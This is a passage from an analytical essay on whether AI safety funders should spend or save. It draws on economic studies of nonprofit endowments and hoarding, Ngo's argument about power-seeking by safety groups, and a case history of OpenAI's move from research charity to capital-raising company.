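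Forecasts have shortened since then, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) documents, but they still differ widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. The milestones differ, and useful safety work might continue after either, but the two dates can serve as short and long deadlines.

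We can include a deadline by multiplying the product by the chance that the deadline does not arrive during the year. The table shows how much spending today would be worth the same as $100 million saved for a year, with *h* still at 5% and *d* at 10%.

| Deadline | Chance that it arrives within the year | Fund earning 7% | Stake that doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $91 million | $171 million |
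| Even odds by 2040 | 5% | $87 million | $163 million |
| Even odds by 2032 | 11% | $82 million | $152 million |
| Even odds by the end of 2027 | 50% | $46 million | $86 million |

Spending is the better choice for the ordinary fund in every row. Even if *d* were zero, a 2040 deadline would turn its gain of 1.65% a year into a loss of about 3%. For the stake that doubles, only the shortest forecast changes the answer, and the AI Futures Project's range falls on both sides of the break-even point, with waiting still better at 35% but much worse at 65%. So an organization that expects AGI very soon cannot easily defend holding its assets, though some of the people most convinced that AGI is near work at the companies whose shares are rising fastest.

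Turning money into research also takes time. Wiblin compared this to constructing a building, where nobody can build the top floor before the ground floor. A charity that plans to spend everything in the last year before AGI may find that the research it wants to fund takes five years.

Saving too long is a worse mistake than spending too early. A charity that spends early has less money if AGI comes late, but it still has the research. If it saves and AGI comes early, it has nothing useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes a similar point about preparation in general, but warns that people can use this reasoning to justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

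### The planner who never spends

Suppose there is no deadline and the product is 1.71 every year. Waiting then beats spending every year, so a charity that follows the rule correctly never spends the money and never does any good. Meanwhile, the 5% annual chance of diversion adds up. After 20 years, the odds are almost two to one that someone has diverted the money.

Wiblin raised a version of this problem with Trammell, saying that a movement that put everything into recruiting and fundraising would look like a Ponzi scheme, and that groups like that had almost always been scams. Trammell answered that returns to spending diminish. A charity's first million dollars might go to an excellent researcher with an urgent project, while its thousandth million goes to something far less useful. Once a fund is large enough, growing it by another 7% adds very little to the good it can do, so it should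 start spending.

He also offered a rule of thumb for when each doubling of a year's spending adds the same amount of good and the present is neither especially important nor unimportant. Each year, donors to a cause should together spend a share of their assets equal to the yearly probability of losing the ability to use them, through drift, seizure or human extinction. If drift and a 2040 deadline each add about 5% to that probability, the share is about 10%.

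The return *r* doesn't appear in this rule. A stake that doubles every year will make the charity so rich that an extra dollar will do little good later, which cancels out the advantage of having more dollars. On these assumptions, fast growth is no reason for a holder of lab equity to spend a smaller share. For the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion, a yearly risk of 1% would mean spending about $1.7 billion a year, and a risk of 10% about $17 billion. These figures are not targets, because the Foundation isn't the only donor to its causes and may not be able to sell shares that quickly. But a board that spends much less should be able to say which assumption it rejects.

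A patient donor also has to recognize when to spend. In March 2020, Trammell thought it unlikely that COVID-19 was a reason for patient donors to spend more, because he expected most of the damage to come within a few years and governments and less patient donors to pay to deal with it. He said a crisis with unusually long-lasting effects would qualify. Without a condition like that, a donor can dismiss every crisis as a temptation to spend too early.

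### Ngo's argument about power

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo (2024), then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking". He meant that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its own power, whether or not its members are selfish. His examples included raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and favoring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants.

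Ngo admitted that nobody can get anything done without some power, but he thought AI safety groups sought it more than most advocacy groups. They care a lot about effectiveness, and power helps with almost any goal. They feel the problem is urgent and that the rest of the world will act too late. They also focus on elites with similar motives, whereas the environmental movement, for example, is broader.

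Ngo predicted that this would provoke a backlash, because people resist anyone who seems to be gathering power and don't much care about the reasons given. He thought this was sensible, since such reasons are often excuses. He pointed to criticism of billionaire funding, journalism that treated AI safety as a conspiracy, and a movement for faster, open-source AI development. As control over AI became more valuable, he expected people extremely good at winning power struggles to join in. He advised safety groups to inform the public, work to prevent any concentration of power, and care more about whether decision-makers are competent than about whether they already worry about AI.

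Commenters pointed out that Ngo's own employer was seeking far more power than any safety group. Ngo had acknowledged in the post that AGI companies do this too, but said people already expected it of them. Others wanted evidence that AI safety groups were worse than, say, the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society. He replied that he had only said "most" advocacy groups and couldn't be sure. His comparison is weak because he didn't measure anything.

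One objection was that asking a government to restrain AI companies gives the person asking hardly any power. Ngo answered that most proposals for regulation would let AI safety people decide which models to allow. More generally, he said, it is very hard to prove that you are gathering power for good reasons, so you will meet resistance anyway. A later reviewer thought that Ngo and many of his readers had underestimated American politics. The reviewer expected AI safety to become a partisan issue as it becomes more prominent, and thought nicer behavior by safety groups wouldn't do much to prevent it.

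If Ngo is right, an organization that builds up influence can't treat *h* and *d* as fixed. As its influence grows, opponents will try harder to take it away, and each meeting with an official may achieve less.

### When the hoard changes the odds

Trammell suggested that the risk of seizure could grow with the size of a fund. Islamic charitable trusts called waqfs came to own more than a tenth of the economy in places such as Egypt and the Ottoman Empire. Many served their purpose for a long time, but most eventually lost their property to governments or to the First World War. Trammell wasn't sure that their size was to blame, since small fortunes disappeared too. A large fund can also pay for good lawyers or be divided into smaller funds.

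Still, the effect could be large. Suppose the chance of diversion starts at 5% and doubles every year, as the stake does in the earlier example. Waiting is worthwhile for the first four years, as the product falls from 1.71 to 1.08, but not in the fifth, when it drops to 0.36. The right time to spend is therefore after the fourth year, but by then there is a 59% chance that someone has already diverted the money. A board that still assumed a 5% annual chance of diversion would keep waiting after the fourth year.

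The model also leaves out any harm that comes from holding the resources. A small shareholding in an AI company may do none, since the company will build the same models whoever owns the shares. But a lab that accumulates capability probably adds risk as it does so. If each year of accumulation adds risk that would take $80 million of safety work to undo, then turning $100 million into $171 million leaves the world worse off. The lab can't avoid this by finding a higher return, because the return and the risk both come from building stronger models.

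## Statistical studies of nonprofits that build up reserves

Nobody has measured how often safety organizations fail to spend what they save, because there are too few of them and most are young. Economists have much better data on American universities, hospitals and service charities, which file accounts with the IRS every year. They have used these data to study whether organizations with large reserves later spend them, and whether managers benefit in the meantime.

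### Why universities save

In 1988, Harvard had an endowment of $4.2 billion and Yale had one of $2.1 billion. An endowment is a fund that an institution invests and mostly doesn't spend. Donors often insist on this, but Hansmann (1990), in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?*, reports that about a third of the average university's endowment carried no such restriction. Universities had chosen to save that part, and Hansmann found surprisingly little written about why.

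The usual justification for saving was fairness to future students, which Hansmann thought a very weak reason. Economies grow, so future students will probably be richer than today's, and saving for them takes from the poorer group to give to the richer. Saving might still do more good in total if investments grow faster than incomes, which is close to Trammell's case for patience. But teaching and research are also investments, so a university that puts a donation into shares is betting that the shares will return more than educating another student or running another experiment. A safety charity makes the same bet when it saves money it could have spent on training researchers.

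Universities might also save as protection against hard times. Yale's endowment in 1986 was 4.4 times its annual budget, enough to replace all its federal funding for twenty years. But net of new gifts, Yale withdrew only about 2.2% a year when money ran short in the 1970s, and it withdrew more than 4.5% only once in 66 years of accounts. Hansmann was cautious about this evidence because share prices had also fallen in the 1970s, which made it a bad time to sell. Still, a university that won't draw on its reserves in hard times needs another reason to hold them.

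Independence is a better reason for universities to have built endowments, at least in the early years. Harvard got 55% of its income from the Massachusetts legislature between 1700 and 1800, and lawmakers used the money to press their religious views. After public funding ended, Harvard and Yale built endowments that supplied more than 40% of their income by the 1840s. This freed them from the legislatures, but Boston's business elite, whose gifts had built Harvard's endowment, came to dominate its administration. When federal money arrived in the 20th century, universities did not build up their endowments to match, as they might have if they had been worried about government influence.

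Hansmann did not settle on one explanation for why universities save. He suspected that they do so partly because donors like to see their gifts last, and he also considered the managers' own interests. *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms* (Core, Guay and Verdi, 2006) credits him with the suggestion that managers might build up an endowment to have a light workload and a secure job. *The Impact of Endowment Shocks on Payouts* (Rosen and Sappington, 2016) quotes his observation that people often treat keeping an endowment "as an objective in its own right", which amounts to goal displacement. But he had no data on managers, and a president who wants to please today's students and professors might instead spend too much.

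### A reserve protects the staff and the director

*The Role of Nonprofit Endowments* (Fisman and Hubbard, 2003) sets out the trade-off that later studies rely on. A company's shareholders absorb its losses, but a nonprofit without savings must cut services in a bad year. The paper's example is a soup kitchen in upper Manhattan. When the stock market fell in 2000 and 2001, more people needed meals just as donors had less to give.

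Suppose a safety charity spends $5 million a year to employ 20 researchers, and its donations fall by 40%. A $2 million reserve would let it keep everyone for a year instead of laying off eight of them. But donations might have fallen because donors disliked how the director was running the charity, and the same reserve would let the director ignore them for that year.

Donors should therefore want a reserve just large enough to protect services, and the right size depends on how well they can watch the managers. Some donors avoid the problem by giving things that managers can't easily divert. One father told Fisman or Hubbard that he had given his daughter's school storm windows for this reason.

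The data cover 4,546 nonprofits from 1987 to 1996. Reserves were larger in fields where revenue was less predictable, as expected if nonprofits hold reserves for protection. States gave their attorneys general between zero and eight of the legal powers on a standard list, but the strength of oversight wasn't correlated with the size of reserves. Oversight may make no difference, or states that already had trouble may have adopted stricter laws.

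The Bishop Estate, a charitable trust in Hawaii, is an extreme case of a misused reserve. It held $10 billion in 1997, and its five trustees used some of the money for political donations and for investments in companies they owned. A journalist exposed the case. But we can't infer from a scandal like this whether ordinary charities with large reserves have a milder version of the problem.

### Measuring an excess

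Core and colleagues looked for that milder version in 41,752 annual returns from 8,727 US nonprofits between 1992 and 2001. They began by estimating how large a reserve each organization would normally hold. Their measure was its cash and investments divided by its annual expenses, which gives the number of years it could keep going without income. They predicted this number from how much the organization's revenue varied, its size, whether it had borrowed in the past ten years, its field, its state and the year. The excess endowment is whatever the prediction leaves over:

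excess endowment = actual years of expenses held − predicted years.

A charity that spends $10 million a year and holds $30 million has three years' expenses in reserve. If similar charities hold one year's expenses, its excess is two years' expenses, or $20 million.

As one would expect, larger revenue swings predicted larger reserves. An extra swing equal to 10% of average revenue raised the predicted reserve by about 1.2 years of expenses for an organization that had not borrowed, and by about half a year for one that had.

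Core and colleagues then considered three reasons for an excess. The organization might be saving for growth, such as a new building. Its donors might be watching so closely that they could safely let it hold more. Or it might have an agency problem. Each reason predicts something different:

| Reason for the excess | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Saving for growth | The excess disappears after a few years as spending rises |
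| Close monitoring by donors | The excess can last, but money doesn't leak into overhead or high pay |
| Agency problem | The excess lasts, and more money goes to overhead and executives |

Most excess endowments persisted. Among organizations that entered the top quarter for excess endowment, 75% were still there a year later. Five years after entering, 62% of the 923 organizations with available data were in the top quarter. An earlier study of companies with excess cash found only 39% in the top quarter after five years.

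Organizations whose excess soon shrank used the money. Over two years, their program spending grew more than that of organizations without a large excess, by a margin of about 16% of total expenses. They also invested much more in buildings and equipment. Organizations that still had the excess after two years did not increase either kind of spending faster than those without a large excess.

Part of this difference comes from how the study sorted the organizations. A charity that doubles its spending halves the number of years its reserve would last, so it tends to fall out of the top quarter and count as one whose excess was temporary. Others stay in the "persistent" group partly because their spending didn't grow. The result still helps show how common such organizations are, but the sorting makes it hard for persistent savers to compare well.

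The results on overhead and pay don't have that problem. Organizations in the top quarter spent 1.77 percentage points less of their budget on programs, which would lower a typical share of 81.3% to 79.5%. They paid their chief executives about 8% more than other organizations of similar size, field and state. Pay for all officers and directors took up 0.4 percentage points more of the budget, 14% above the average share. When Core and colleagues counted only money that donors had not restricted, the gap in program spending nearly doubled, to 3.3 points, and the gap in chief executives' pay rose to about 15%. This fits the idea that managers take advantage of money they control.

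In dollars, the effects are modest. At the median organization, which has annual expenses of about $18 million, 1.77 percentage points is about $320,000 a year. The median chief executive earned $157,500, so 8% is about $12,600. Few people would keep $20 million from a good cause for $12,600. A less demanding job could matter more to them, but there were no data on how hard the managers worked.

The pay gap could also have an innocent cause, since the head of a charity with a large fund has more to manage than the head of one with the same budget and no savings. Most of Core and colleagues' results held up in several other versions of their model. But when they left out health organizations, the link between savings and officers' and directors' pay became too weak to distinguish from chance, except when they counted only unrestricted money.

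### The replication

*A Replication of "Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-profit Firms"* (Calabrese and Gupta, 2019) reproduced some of the original study's results. Excess endowments were associated with higher pay for chief executives and other managers, but not with growth in program spending. Unlike the original study, the replication found that organizations with a persistent excess invested more in fixed assets such as buildings.

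Calabrese and Gupta then changed the model's specification to fit the theory better, and several of the main results reversed.

| | Core and colleagues | Calabrese and Gupta's changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the budget spent on programs | Lower with an excess | Higher |
| Growth in program spending | No faster where the excess lasts | Faster |
| Investment in fixed assets | No higher where the excess lasts | Higher |
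| Executives' pay | Higher | Lower |

A model's specification is the set of variables it includes and the form in which it includes them. Charities' accounts don't report excess endowment, so it must be estimated with a model, and the result depends heavily on the specification. The original benchmark explained only about 24% of the differences in reserves among organizations. The other 76% includes the effects of greed and caution, but also those of a large bequest, a planned laboratory or an unusually risky line of work. If a model leaves out the planned laboratory, a charity that is saving for it will appear to have an agency problem.

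Results can also reverse depending on whether a study compares charities with each other or follows the same charities over time. For example, charities in expensive cities may have both high salaries and rich donors, so a comparison between charities would show a link between pay and reserves even if no director ever got a raise because reserves grew. Following the same charities over time might show no link, or the opposite one.

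Calabrese and Gupta concluded that the evidence for agency problems was weaker than the original study had suggested. That seems right, but they didn't show that reserves are harmless. Both studies found higher pay for managers under the original model, and Core and colleagues had already confirmed their result with several other benchmarks. The replication does rule out treating an excess endowment by itself as a sign of bad management.

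Lo, Matveyev and Zeume (2025), in *The Risk, Reward, and Asset Allocation of Nonprofit Endowment Funds*, used tax filings from 374,351 nonprofits and also found evidence more favorable to saving. Organizations with endowments were better at increasing their spending on the mission. But most endowments earned less than an ordinary index fund would have, especially small ones that managed their own money. A charity that justifies waiting by its expected return, as in the calculation with *r*, should probably lower its estimate of that return unless it plans to buy an index fund.

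### Do universities hoard?

Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2014), in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, found that after losses, American universities paid out less from their endowments than their own policies called for, but after gains they followed those policies. Brown and colleagues called this "endowment hoarding". A manager who wanted to protect a fund for its own sake would behave this way. The hoarding was strongest where the fund was close to its value at the start of the president's term, as one would expect if presidents didn't want to leave behind a smaller fund than they had found.

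The behavior is hard to defend as prudent, because a reserve is supposed to help in those years. Brown and colleagues also found that universities cut faculty positions after losses but apparently spared administrators.

Rosen and Sappington challenged the result. Brown and colleagues had measured shocks by multiplying each year's investment return by how much the university depended on its endowment. On that measure, a guaranteed 3% return would count as a positive shock every year, even though the return was fully expected. Three-quarters of the observations counted as positive shocks, while the negative ones came mostly from the crashes of 2001–02 and 2008–09. The study therefore compared universities' responses to crashes with their responses to fairly ordinary years.

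Rosen and Sappington instead predicted each endowment's value from its value in the previous two years and treated the gap between the actual and predicted values as the shock. Using data on more than 700 universities, they found that an unexpected gain of 10% raised the next year's payout by about 13%, and an unexpected loss of 10% cut it by about the same amount. They also applied Brown and colleagues' measure to this larger group, which included universities that don't grant doctorates, and found no clear difference between the effects of gains and losses.

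Their study suggests that the hoarding result is fragile, but some doubt remains. When the analysis included three years of past shocks, losses cut payouts by about a third more than gains raised them. This difference could easily be due to chance, though it is in the direction expected from hoarding.

A bigger difficulty arises in applying either study to an organization that promised to spend its savings. A university that pays out 5% of its fund every year responds equally to gains and losses, so it passes Rosen and Sappington's test, but it never uses up the fund. That is reasonable for a university that means to last forever, but a charity that promised to spend its money before AGI arrives could behave the same way and also pass the test.

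### More money, same number of students

Even when an organization spends its gains, the mission may not benefit much. *The Effect of Endowments on Access to Selective Colleges and Universities* (Bulman, 2025) followed 201 private American colleges from 2003 to 2023. Colleges with similar rankings earned quite different investment returns. Among the top 25 liberal arts colleges, average annual returns ranged from 5% to 12%. Since investment luck has little to do with how a college treats its students, Bulman could use these differences to estimate the effect of extra wealth.

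Doubling the endowment raised annual spending on a college's main activities, including teaching, student services and administration, by 23%, or about $15,000 per student. Enrollment didn't grow, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even a modest increase. About 17% of the extra spending went to financial aid, but higher prices for tuition and housing offset most of that aid. The colleges became harder to get into, rose in the rankings, and enrolled a smaller share of Black, Hispanic and American Indian students.

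All 201 colleges had mission statements that stressed access and diversity. By that standard, doubling the endowment either did nothing for the mission or set it back. But colleges also exist to teach, and students may well learn more when a college spends another $15,000 on each of them. Bulman's figures don't show whether the colleges moved away from their purpose or pursued the part of it that also improves their ranking.

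Nearly all of the extra teaching would count as success under program spending, the measure Core and colleagues used. Bulman could detect the problem only because students are easy to count.

In *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), Mersland and Strøm also used a measure closer to the mission, the size of the average loan. Microfinance lenders make small loans to poor people, and critics feared that the pursuit of profit would lead them to richer customers, who take larger loans. Across 11 years of data on lenders in many countries, the average loan didn't grow, and lenders didn't shift toward city customers either. More profitable lenders did tend to make larger loans, so the pressure critics feared was probably real, but lower costs could offset it. Loan size is an imperfect guide, since a poor customer whose business does well may also want to borrow more.

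### Applying the findings to AI safety

Very little of this research covers organizations like the OpenAI Foundation. Fisman and Hubbard left out grant-making foundations, as did Core and colleagues. Fisman and Hubbard also dropped any organization with reserves worth more than 100 years of expenses, presumably as a data error or an outlier. At its recent pace of about $1.5 billion in approved grants a year, the OpenAI Foundation has enough assets to last about 110 years even if they earned nothing, compared with an average of two years in Core and colleagues' data.

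A model built on hospitals and colleges would classify almost any safety charity's savings as excessive if the charity was waiting for better research opportunities, because the benchmark doesn't include future opportunities, the main reason such a charity gives for waiting. Five years is also a short time to judge someone who expects AGI in 2040, though it is a long time for someone who expects it in 2028.

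The case for a moderate reserve applies well to small safety groups. A group that depends on two or three donors has unpredictable revenue and probably can't borrow, so two or three years' expenses in the bank shouldn't worry anyone. Harvard's early history fits resource dependence theory's prediction that savings make an organization more independent, but a group that takes its endowment from an AI company may only be changing the form of its dependence.

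It is also reasonable to expect a large reserve to last. Most excesses persisted, and that finding holds whatever the managers wanted. Calabrese and Gupta's results don't contradict it. A charity that describes its savings as a temporary stage is predicting that it will differ from most of the organizations in the data, so it should be able to say when that stage will end.

US taxes on college endowments also give some support to Trammell's suggestion that the risk of seizure grows with the size of a fund. A 2017 law imposed a 1.4% tax on the investment returns of some endowments. Tait (2025), in *Revisiting Henry Hansmann*, describes proposals to raise this to 21% for some institutions, and Bulman reports that Congress passed higher rates in 2025, with the highest for colleges that have the most money per student. A tax on returns takes much less than a seizure would, but lawmakers clearly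 took size into account.

The share of a budget that goes to programs is almost useless for judging a frontier lab. A lab whose stated purpose is to build AGI that benefits humanity can count the cost of training a more powerful model as program spending. If it spent 95% of its budget this way, it would score better than a charity that spent 80% on testing models for dangerous behavior and 20% on running its office. Counting only direct safety work would help, but Bulman's colleges are a reason for caution even then, because a lab could double its safety budget by paying the same researchers twice as much.

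Labs may also go wrong by spending excess money rather than holding it. Core and colleagues found that nonprofits with excess endowments mostly kept them. Companies with spare cash are more likely to use it. Some studies Core and colleagues cite found that companies spent it on bad acquisitions and excessive investment, though a larger study found only modest signs of this. A lab would probably put the money into computing power, staff and new products, all of which it could describe as preparation for safety work, so an outsider who looks for idle money would probably miss the problem.

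None of these studies measures stored talent, influence or technical capability. Bulman's method might eventually work for studying financial reserves, if several charities came to hold stakes in different AI companies. Some stakes would rise much faster than others for reasons largely unrelated to how the charities were run, and researchers could then see whether the luckier charities did more direct safety work. For now there are too few such charities for a useful comparison.

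## Case history: OpenAI from research charity to capital-raising company

OpenAI has left an unusually full written record of how it came to accumulate capital. Every few years it has publicly explained why it needs more money than it expected and how it will keep that money from displacing its mission. Readers can compare each explanation with what OpenAI did next.

### From donations to the Charter

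OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research lab that would work for humanity's benefit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its founders treated freedom from investors as the safeguard that would let researchers concentrate on doing good. They also said they would encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents. Donors, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, had pledged $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

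Most of the pledged money never came as cash. In a history of its structure, OpenAI (2024) reported receiving $137 million in cash donations, plus computing credits and discounts. That might have been enough if, as the founders believed, progress had depended more on top researchers' ideas than on supercomputers.

By 2018 OpenAI had changed its mind. In its Charter, it expected to need substantial resources and argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The Charter offers no evidence for that judgment, and most of what OpenAI did later follows from it.

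As a new safeguard, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first, for example one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This is much more specific than most promises of restraint, but OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is. Not For Private Gain (2026), an update from the campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, cites an interview in which Altman expected OpenAI to have what he would call AGI by the end of the year. Anyone who believes that should probably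 also give OpenAI's strongest rivals a better-than-even chance within two years. OpenAI could still avoid helping them by judging that it was ahead or that they weren't careful enough.

Altman (2026) left the promise out of *Our principles* and wrote instead that OpenAI expected to need periods of collaboration with governments and other AGI developers before going further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter is still on OpenAI's website, and California made publishing it a condition of the 2025 restructuring. The promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that it isn't.

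### The capped-profit company

In 2019, OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, mostly for computing power and staff. Donors were not going to give that much. OpenAI therefore created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, in which investors and employees could earn a limited return (OpenAI, 2019).

OpenAI agreed in advance with each investor on a cap on returns. In the first round, the cap was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits would otherwise have come to $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the $2 billion above the cap. A cap that high would not limit returns from an ordinarily successful company, but OpenAI had in mind a future in which AGI earned far more than the company owed its investors.

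OpenAI had other safeguards. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold stakes in the company, and members with stakes couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The documents investors signed began with a warning, in a large purple box, that the mission came first. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020) asked what would stop OpenAI from later raising the cap on returns from 100 times the investment to 1,000 times. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025.

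OpenAI also said in 2019 that it would focus on new technology rather than commercial products. It hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. That July, co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the point of licensing technology was to pay for building AGI, and that OpenAI would refuse any license that went against the mission.

The plan to leave products for later lasted about a year. By 2020, OpenAI had to show that it could earn revenue before achieving AGI to raise more capital, so it built its first product. ChatGPT followed in 2022. The move into products attracted less attention than the changes to OpenAI's legal structure, but it may have mattered more, because OpenAI now had customers to serve and sales to increase while it was still deciding how to make AGI safe.

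### The end of the cap

In May 2023, Altman told Congress that OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its long-term mission. According to Not for Private Gain, he listed the nonprofit's full control, the profit caps, a mostly independent board, and a rule reserving AGI for the nonprofit to govern. In December 2024, OpenAI's board proposed a structure that would have removed most of these protections.

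Under the December 2024 plan, OpenAI's business would become a public benefit corporation and run itself, while the nonprofit would hold shares and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI said that it again needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted ordinary shares. Investors already had some leverage because $6.6 billion of recent funding would turn into debt if OpenAI did not restructure, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (The Decoder, 2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy work, worried that a rich nonprofit would leave the business free to become a "normal company".

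OpenAI changed the plan under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control but that the profit cap would be removed. Altman said a cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but there were now many.

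That reasoning is only half convincing. If competition keeps profits down, investors will rarely reach the cap, so removing it costs the nonprofit little. But investors would then have little reason to care about the cap, and some had reportedly refused to invest unless it was removed. They may have wanted simpler shares or thought one company could still dominate.

In October 2025 the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Whether it did well out of the exchange depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps had let investors and employees take $1 trillion in all. (OpenAI has not disclosed the real figure.) Leaving aside a small stake the nonprofit had before and a warrant for extra shares that it has now, it would receive:

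| Total profits OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit now does better if OpenAI becomes a very successful company of a familiar kind, and it can start spending sooner. It does much worse in the scenario for which OpenAI created the profit cap.

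The attorneys general also obtained new safeguards. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security, and the company must report publicly each year on its progress toward the mission. The nonprofit kept its power to appoint the company's directors and halt the release of models, but lost its right to govern AGI.

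### OpenAI's case for more capital

Several nonprofits and labor leaders accused OpenAI of failing to protect its charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers gave its fullest defense in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They argued that the nonprofit had transferred assets to the company in 2019 for a stake of equal value, based on an independent valuation, and that this stake still served charity.

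The lawyers also argued that the mission was impossible without a great deal of money. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. Without comparable funds, the lawyers wrote, OpenAI would fall behind companies that had no charitable mission. Many investors had declined because of OpenAI's structure, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it.

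Costs did rise, which is good reason to think OpenAI could not have stayed at the frontier on donations. But staying at the frontier was a means to its mission, and its Charter said it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others build beneficial AGI. An organization with $137 million could have tested other companies' models or worked on policy.

The argument also sets no limit on how much OpenAI needs. If OpenAI needs whatever its rivals have, it needs more each time they raise more, and it has some influence over how much they raise. In its 2024 history, OpenAI partly credited its own progress for the "vibrant" competition in AI. That is hard to reconcile with Bethany McLean's view that the industry would hardly notice if OpenAI disappeared. OpenAI's influence on its rivals also makes *a*, the risk added by building in the earlier arithmetic for capability, larger than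 McLean supposed.

The investors' conditions are an even weaker justification, because OpenAI chose to take money on those terms. Resource dependence theory predicts this kind of drift.

OpenAI also changed its stated reason for raising money. In 2019, the reason was to build AGI. In May 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions, to make its services available to everyone, and he counted people's use of ChatGPT as one of the most direct ways of fulfilling the mission. If so, growth itself fulfills the mission instead of preparing for it. Not For Private Gain wrote in its 2025 statement that OpenAI had raised its commercial goals "from means to end", which is close to the definition of goal displacement.

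OpenAI can fairly reply that its mission is broader than safety. Most of the more than 300 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2024 paid nothing, and many presumably benefited. But a larger audience for ChatGPT doesn't lower the risk from AI, so expanding it isn't direct safety work. Two people who donated to OpenAI in 2015, one because they feared AI and the other because they hoped it would cure diseases, could reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI has kept its word.

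### The missing "safely"

US charities describe their mission each year on a tax form. Gioino counted six changes to OpenAI's description in nine filings, though the wordings given in the article change only five times.

| Tax year | OpenAI's description of its mission |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity, with no need for financial return; help build "safe AI technology"; share plans openly |
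| 2018–2020 | Much the same, but by 2020 without the line about openness |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity, with no need for financial return; deploy safe AI responsibly |
| 2022–2023 | The same, except that the AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who noticed the last change, took it as an explicit signal that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of safety. He also warned that the two boards would be hard to hold accountable for safety if neither organization's mission mentioned it.

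The removal of "safely" is weaker evidence of a change in aims than it looks. The word had been in the description for only two years, although every earlier version mentioned safe AI. The new sentence is almost the same as the 2018 Charter's, which never included "safely". OpenAI had therefore used both versions for years, and dropping one doesn't necessarily mean its aims changed. Its legal purpose is in its certificate of incorporation, which the restructuring did not change. Ebrahim's worry about accountability is also less pressing now that the company's directors have a specific duty on safety.

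The 2024 form also left out the phrase about having no need for financial return, which had been in every earlier filing. By then OpenAI had been taking investors' money for five years, so a reader who relied on tax forms would have noticed the drift very late.

*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced OpenAI's founding announcement on the day it came out, including a hope that AI would be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". Someone may have wanted to weaken the commitment, or may just have been tidying a clumsy sentence. The removal deprives critics of a phrase they could quote. The original wording can establish what OpenAI was willing to put its name to, but not why anyone changed it.

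### Funding good works and governing AI

Legal scholars Alexandra Andhov and Ian Murray (2026) base their analysis on the whole sequence of changes. According to the University of Auckland's *OpenAI's evolution examined amid Musk lawsuit*, they found that OpenAI adopted safeguards at every stage, and that a few important funders, commercial relationships and the need for capital put pressure on those safeguards. They call the result gradual mission drift.

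Their most useful argument is that OpenAI's mission concerns how people develop and distribute AI, not paying for good works out of the proceeds. If OpenAI released a dangerous model and the Foundation then gave $25 billion to medical research, the grants might save many lives, but OpenAI would still have failed at the task it was founded for. On this view, even generous grants could be a sign of drift if the Foundation's directors came to see giving money away as their main job.

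Some evidence suggests that they do see it that way. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI had described governing the company as the nonprofit's first function.

Andhov goes too far in saying that the Foundation has no direct control over the business. The Foundation can replace the company's directors, and the head of its safety committee testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay to a model's release. A better criticism is that nearly the same people sit on both boards, so the Foundation's control depends on whether they are willing to overrule decisions they made as company directors.

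Gradual drift does not establish goal displacement either. Andhov and Murray mostly describe pressures and legal changes. Leaders who sincerely believed that only a rich OpenAI could make AGI safe might have made the same changes under the same pressures.

### Musk's lawsuit

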